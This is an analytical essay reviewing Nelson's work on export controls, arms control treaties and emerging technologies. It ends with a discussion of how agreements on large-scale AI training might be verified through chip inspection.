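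Nelson also argued that controls should be "threat-based, rather than technology-based". Officials would anticipate how someone might use a technology to cause harm, instead of waiting for it to conflict with existing rules. Anticipation alone would not have prevented the trouble over intrusion software. Wassenaar's members began with a clear threat, repressive governments spying on their citizens, but went wrong in describing the products involved. In 2021, the European Union began requiring licenses for unlisted surveillance tools when the authorities tell an exporter that the tools may be used for repression. Like other catch-all clauses, this rule spares officials from describing every product in advance, but they still have to judge the buyer's intentions.

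Her other proposal is "cross-regime harmonization", in which regimes would warn one another about technologies that concern several of them. Her example is drones, which are on the missile regime's list and both of Wassenaar's lists, for munitions and dual-use goods. Governments have also discussed them under a United Nations convention on inhumane weapons. Wassenaar's experts already keep informal contact with their counterparts in the missile regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's 2025 statement. Shared technical advice is useful, but a member can still veto a change.

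### Treaties that can change

Nelson recommends designing treaties to adapt. In her working paper, she borrows the idea of "dynamic obligations" from the legal scholar Edwin Smith, under which parties write an agreement that lets them change their commitments by consent as circumstances shift, while keeping its purpose. She also wants negotiators to plan for surprises before talks begin and to use the talks to gather information. Her example is the 1974 Vladivostok meeting between Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev, where the American side sought to learn more about the Soviet arsenal and the two leaders settled the basic framework for SALT II.

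She also favors broad agreements. Following the strategist Donald Brennan, she argues that negotiators should ask what forces each country needs for deterrence and then adjust all kinds of weapons to fit, instead of removing one hazard at a time. She accepts that broad agreements are harder to negotiate and that a narrow or short one may sometimes be the best available.

Finally, she recommends standing bodies in which the parties can settle ambiguities and complaints. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had one, the Standing Consultative Commission. Nelson also praises the Joint Commission of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal for resolving disputes. Such commissions can help only while governments want to keep an agreement. The United States left the Iran deal in May 2018, a month after her paper appeared.

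Dynamic obligations have a similar weakness because they rely on consent. The parties to the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty signed an adapted version in 1999 that replaced alliance ceilings with national ones. NATO countries refused to ratify it while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova, and it never took effect. Wassenaar's control list is also a kind of dynamic obligation, since members regularly revise it by consensus, and Russia's veto shows how that process can fail.

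### The arms control paradox

Nelson made maintaining and modernizing the regimes a priority, which is in tension with her doubts about them. In 2018 she predicted that they would have "a limited lifespan if left alone", and in 2022 she wrote that "the prognosis is poor" and that efforts to update them had achieved little. She also quoted Robert Jervis's warning that banning an activity can make it more attractive.

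Considering old and new technologies separately resolves part of the tension. "New technologies only mean new problems for nonproliferation—the old ones don't go away," Nelson writes, and governments can still use a control list that omits malware to stop a shipment of centrifuge parts. Governments seem to share this view. SIPRI found no significant effort in 2025 to dismantle the existing instruments, even as states increasingly acted outside them. Nelson's main remedy for the regimes is to update them, but she says updating usually fails, and how to make it work remains unresolved.

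Nelson's call to shore up the regimes does not settle whether Wassenaar should keep Russia as a member. In January 2024, American and European officials discussed excluding Russia or continuing without it, according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024). Without Russia, the regime could update its control list more easily, but it would lose Russia's commitment to the shared rules, however weak that commitment has become.

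Her 2026 book, *The Arms Control Paradox*, builds on the working paper's idea that negotiators trying to limit their losses prefer narrow agreements, although managing uncertainty requires broad ones. The book's paradox concerns the wider security environment. According to the publisher's description, states urgently need agreements that cover more actors and more weapons to reduce uncertainty, but growing uncertainty makes such agreements nearly impossible to reach. Older agreements were based on assumptions of transparency, reciprocity and predictability that no longer hold. Nelson therefore proposes an adaptive approach that manages ambiguity instead of trying to eliminate it.

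Nelson's nuclear case suggests that governments can escape the paradox when the major suppliers share a goal. The discovery of Iraq's program was alarming, but it showed suppliers what a determined buyer would seek, and the major suppliers all wanted to prevent another such program. The war in Ukraine, by contrast, set members of the same regime against each other and made agreement harder.

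## How was the argument received, and what counts against it?

Few published responses appear to address Nelson's argument directly. The most substantial is Alexander Montgomery's argument that obtaining weapons technology is only the start of building a weapon. Montgomery commented on several drafts of Nelson's 2022 journal article, which cites his working paper *Double or Nothing* (2020), so he is not an outside critic. In the working paper, he warned that the unchecked spread of technologies such as 3D printing and AI might threaten strategic stability.

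By July 2026, people had downloaded Nelson's 2019 draft 130 times from SSRN, an online archive of working papers. That is a small number, but it excludes readers of the journal version and the *Lawfare* essay.

The publisher's listing for Nelson's 2026 book carries three endorsements, which are marketing rather than independent reviews. Francesca Giovannini of Harvard calls the book "the definitive roadmap for a new era of diplomacy." Anne-Marie Slaughter, the chief executive of New America, where Nelson works, praises its argument about managing uncertainty. Amy Woolf, a nuclear weapons specialist, values its reminder that arms control can do more than reduce the number of weapons. None of them mentions emerging technology. The book came out less than three months ago, so academic journals have had little time to review it.

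A blunter response came from a reader commenting on Nelson's *The death of the INF Treaty has lessons for arms control* (2019) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The reader called the article "naive", arguing that only political will can enforce a treaty. Scholars have made much the same point at greater length, though not in reply to Nelson.

### Did technology or politics end the treaties?

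The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. In her 2022 essay, Nelson writes that it "unraveled because of disputes over newer technologies," including missiles and drones. Anderson and Nelson (2019) had given a more political account in *The INF Treaty*. They begin with Russia's decision to break the treaty and then ask why both governments had come to value it less.

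Their answer starts with Vladimir Putin's complaint in 2007 that North Korea, India, Iran, Pakistan and others could have missiles that only Russia and the United States had given up. That October, the two governments asked other countries to discuss joining the ban, but China and others were uninterested or opposed. Russia then secretly developed a banned cruise missile, the SSC-8. The United States confronted Russia in 2013, made the accusation public in 2014 and withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

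The SSC-8 was a ground-launched cruise missile of intermediate range, a type the treaty had banned since 1987, so it did not exploit a gap in the text. Russia raised the dispute over drones by accusing the United States of breaking the treaty with armed drones, among other things. Anderson and Nelson call Russia's accusations "spurious" and note that they emerged only after the United States had confronted Russia. Nelson's 2022 essay therefore presents the drone dispute as a cause, while her earlier article treated it as a countercharge.

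Technology did matter in other ways. By 2017, six states had shorter-range ballistic missiles and six had intermediate-range ones, despite the Missile Technology Control Regime. These missiles had spread, but they were a kind of weapon that dated from the early Cold War. Russia also feared that the United States could cripple its nuclear forces with cyberattacks, space weapons and precise conventional missiles, then use missile defenses to stop whatever Russia fired back. American officials denied that the United States had that aim or ability. New weapons made the old arms control bargain look worse to Russia because it already distrusted the United States.

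Nelson's best answer is that a better-designed treaty could have coped with some of this. The INF Treaty had no expiry date, but its inspections ended in 2001. It had no regular review conferences and no procedure for considering how technology might change the value of the banned missiles. Its commission for settling disputes met only on request. Anderson and Nelson recommend regular reviews, inspections for as long as a treaty lasts, and closer consultation with allies.

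But the United States waited more than three years after confronting Russia to convene the commission, so the treaty's design was not the only problem. The two authors also concede that Russia had come to see this and other agreements as relics of a time when it was weak, which would probably have endangered the treaty whatever its design.

In the *Bulletin*, Nelson argues more broadly that states are less likely to leave a treaty the more access and information it provides. The INF Treaty fits this pattern, since it supplied much less information once inspections ended, but three other agreements do not.

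Under the Open Skies Treaty, members flew unarmed observation planes over one another's territory and shared the pictures. The United States left in November 2020, citing Russian limits on flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border, and Russia followed in December 2021. American critics of the treaty also argued that satellites had made the flights largely redundant. If so, technology weakened the treaty by giving one member a better way to watch the others, which is nearly the opposite of the mechanism Nelson describes.

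According to the same *Bulletin* article, the 2015 Iran nuclear deal had the most intrusive monitoring of any agreement yet negotiated. The United States had left the deal eighteen months before the article appeared, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. President Trump objected that some of those limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its conduct in the region. In her 2022 essay, Nelson explains the withdrawal in a similar way, without reference to new technology. She had also recommended the deal's "snapback" of sanctions as a model for nearly automatic responses to violations. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in August 2025 and United Nations sanctions returned the next month, but this did not revive the deal.

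New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, by the treaty's counting rules, and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine. The treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years. The two governments used it in 2021, so the treaty expired in February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to the main limits for another year, but the two sides reached no formal agreement.

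Nelson's technological argument is stronger here, because Russia was developing what she calls "exotic" systems. One was Avangard, a hypersonic glide vehicle, which separates from a rocket and maneuvers toward its target at more than five times the speed of sound. Péczeli (2024) points out in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* that New START applied to Avangard because an intercontinental missile carries it. The treaty also let either side raise "a new kind of strategic offensive arm" in a joint commission. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo and nuclear-powered cruise missile were harder cases, and bringing them under the limits would have required Russia's consent. The treaty had a process for adapting to new weapons, but it expired before the two governments used that process for these two.

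### Can new weapons make war less likely?

Nelson's concern about new technology depends on the assumption that its spread usually makes the world more dangerous. Her 2025 article complicates that assumption. She finds that cyber weapons, hypersonic glide vehicles, armed drones and lethal autonomous weapons (which can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike) could all contribute to strategic stability.

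She applies two tests. One is defensive advantage: whether a technology makes it easier to protect territory or forces than to attack them. The other is distinguishability: whether other states can tell weapons meant for defense from weapons meant for attack. Both matter because of the security dilemma, in which one state arms to protect itself, its neighbor feels threatened and arms too, and both end up less safe. Robert Jervis combined the same two variables in 1978 to describe four situations:

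| | Others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones | The weapons look alike |
|---|---|---|
| **Defense has the advantage** | Safest: states can protect themselves without alarming others | States may misread one another, but attacking is still difficult |
| **Offense has the advantage** | States that buy offensive weapons reveal something about their plans | Most dangerous: striking first pays, and nobody can safely trust a neighbor |

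A technology can do well on one test and badly on the other. Cheap armed drones can help a defender by inflicting heavy losses on advancing tanks, but an invading army can use the same drones. A glide vehicle that can evade missile defenses may give its owner less reason to fire first in a crisis, because the owner is confident that it could always retaliate. Yet Péczeli warns that these weapons leave less time for decisions and that their unpredictable paths hide the target.

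Researchers disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more in cyber conflict. *Deception and Detection* (2026), in *International Security*, argues that automation helps defenders more, partly because hacking requires creative deception. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns that although AI has traditionally helped defenders, newer systems may help attackers more. Both judgments predate the AI systems of late 2026.

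The 2025 finding is also limited to what "some implementations" of each technology may do, so other uses could still make war more likely. Other scholars give more weight to those uses. The 2026 roundtable *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that widespread sensors, AI analysis and precise conventional weapons may together put at risk mobile nuclear missiles, which deter an attack because an enemy can't easily find them. In a 2025 report for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto argue that alarm about new technologies in general is often exaggerated, but that some technologies pose specific threats, such as encouraging a first strike.

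Nelson's 2025 article revises her earlier view of diffusion. In 2022, she treated the spread of technology as a danger that controls should slow. She now writes that diffusion is more likely to have stabilizing effects when it comes with arms control that limits the qualities of weapons rather than their quantities. She has not withdrawn her claim that new technologies get past control lists. But if diffusion can be useful, the failure of a control is no longer enough to show that the world has become less safe, since a drone that gets past a list may still help a country defend itself.

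Matthew Kroenig, whose warning about 3D-printed nuclear parts Nelson answered in 2015, also doubts that new weapons are destabilizing in themselves. *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War* (Kroenig, 2021) argues that states usually use technology to pursue aims they already have. In his view, the United States and its allies would use a military advantage to deter attacks, while Russia or China might use one to attack a vulnerable American ally, and that war could turn nuclear. He also rejects the idea that a government afraid of losing its nuclear weapons must fire them, because he says it has less risky options.

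Kroenig thinks a weapon's effect depends mainly on who has it, whereas Nelson's tests concern what the weapon does and what others can learn from it. Kroenig therefore wants the United States to keep its lead and prevent destabilizing technologies from reaching Russia and China. Nelson accepts in her 2025 article that wider diffusion could help if governments agree on the right limits.

Kroenig finds it "extremely difficult to imagine" the United States or its allies using a new advantage to attack Russia or China. But Anderson and Nelson write that Russian leaders lost faith in the INF Treaty partly because they feared a disarming American strike. Even if Kroenig is right, an American advantage may therefore be less stabilizing than he expects, because a rival reacts to what it thinks the United States could do.

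### Can arms control adapt?

Anna Péczeli, a researcher at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, agrees with much of Nelson's account of the problem. She writes that many new technologies cannot be counted and are not suited to inspection. But she thinks governments can manage them with existing tools if they try to restrain the most dangerous uses instead of the technologies themselves.

Some of Nelson's examples still involve numbers. A successor to New START could cap hypersonic glide vehicles. Under another proposal, from former American nuclear official Linton Brooks, Russia and the United States would exchange ten-year plans for the number and location of their missile defense interceptors, update the plans annually and promise not to change them without, say, three years' notice. This would make missile defenses more predictable without limiting them, which is close to what Nelson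 means by uncertainty management.

Other proposals restrict behavior. The United States, Russia and China could agree to keep their satellites at least 700 kilometers from one another's high-altitude satellites, some of which give warning of nuclear attack. Other countries could check compliance by tracking orbits, and the target's owner would have some warning if a satellite came too close. States could also promise not to launch cyber operations against one another's nuclear command systems. Péczeli admits this would be hard to verify and relies on the threat of retaliation to discourage cheating.

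Péczeli's case is strongest for weapons that only a few governments possess. She chooses a narrow definition of emerging technology that leaves out 3D printing, so her proposals do little about the files and commercial goods in Nelson's account of export controls. She is also pessimistic about the near future, saying that the conditions for arms control have been largely missing for fifteen years and that "the primary problems are still political." In her view, technology makes an agreement harder to design, but governments are not negotiating one because they distrust each other and seek military advantage.

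Metis' *Conventional arms control and emerging technologies*, a German study, also proposes qualitative limits. It covers hypersonic glide vehicles, autonomous weapons and brain-computer interfaces, none of which suits limits based on counting units. A qualitative limit on autonomous weapons might require a person to approve each attack. Inspectors would not have to count drones, but the limit would be hard to verify, because a drone that needs a person's approval can look identical to one that does not, and a software update can remove the need for approval.

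In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth draw on the history of weapons bans to argue that a ban on all military uses of AI is probably unworkable, but that limits on particular uses may be possible. They argue that success depends on whether states want a limit, given the weapon's military value and how horrifying people find it, and on whether states can make the limit work. This view fits Nelson's doubts about regulating AI as a whole, but it leaves more room for narrow agreements than her preference for broad ones does.

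Although it is not a reply to Nelson, the political scientist Jane Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) more directly challenges her paradox, in which growing uncertainty makes agreements nearly impossible. According to the New Books Network's summary, Vaynman finds that uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics, after a change of leader or during unrest, can make agreement possible. States that had relied on informal understandings protect themselves with lightly monitored agreements, while states that had expected to be deceived take a calculated risk on agreements with intensive verification.

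The INF Treaty seems to fit the second pattern. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and in 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union, which had long expected each other to cheat, began inspecting each other's missile bases. Nelson and Vaynman may both be right, because they describe different kinds of uncertainty. A new leader gives a rival some reason to test whether the old hostility remains. Uncertainty about what a new weapon can do gives no such reason, and may make both sides reluctant to give the weapon up.

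### Is digital transparency impossible?

One of the last slides in Nelson's 2018 lecture reads "Transparency in digital realm impossible." A year later, she wrote in the *Bulletin* that new technologies had already improved verification. She was discussing missiles, so the two statements don't strictly conflict. An article in War on the Rocks contrasts digital verification with physical inspection, describing how American inspectors used to ski around Russian facilities looking for anything odd. Inspectors can't check the internet that way, but the article argues that governments have hardly exhausted the possibilities of digital-age verification.

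Large-scale AI training is a good test of Nelson's argument because it produces a file but requires a lot of equipment. Developers train the most capable models on many thousands of specialized chips, in data centers that use huge amounts of electricity. Satellites can spot the buildings and cooling equipment. Inspectors could count the chips and compare the total with sales records, much as they once compared the number of tanks with the number declared.

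The inspectors could then check how the owner used the chips. A site with 10,000 chips running for 30 days has 7.2 million chip-hours. If the owner's records account for only 5 million, the inspectors can ask about the other 2.2 million. To test the records, they could pick a short stretch of training at random, repeat it on a computer they trust and see whether the results match.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent approaches to this kind of verification, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programs. They conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI development, but that many of the necessary technologies do not yet exist or have not been seriously tested. The devices would also have to protect commercial and military secrets,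 or governments would refuse to install them.

These methods work only for chips that inspectors know about. A government could hide a data center or divide the work among several small ones, and more efficient training would reduce the number of chips it needed. Inspectors would also struggle to tell whether an army was using a permitted model to sort supply requests or to choose targets. Once someone copies a model's weights to a private computer, inspectors can't trace the copy by counting the chips used to train the model.
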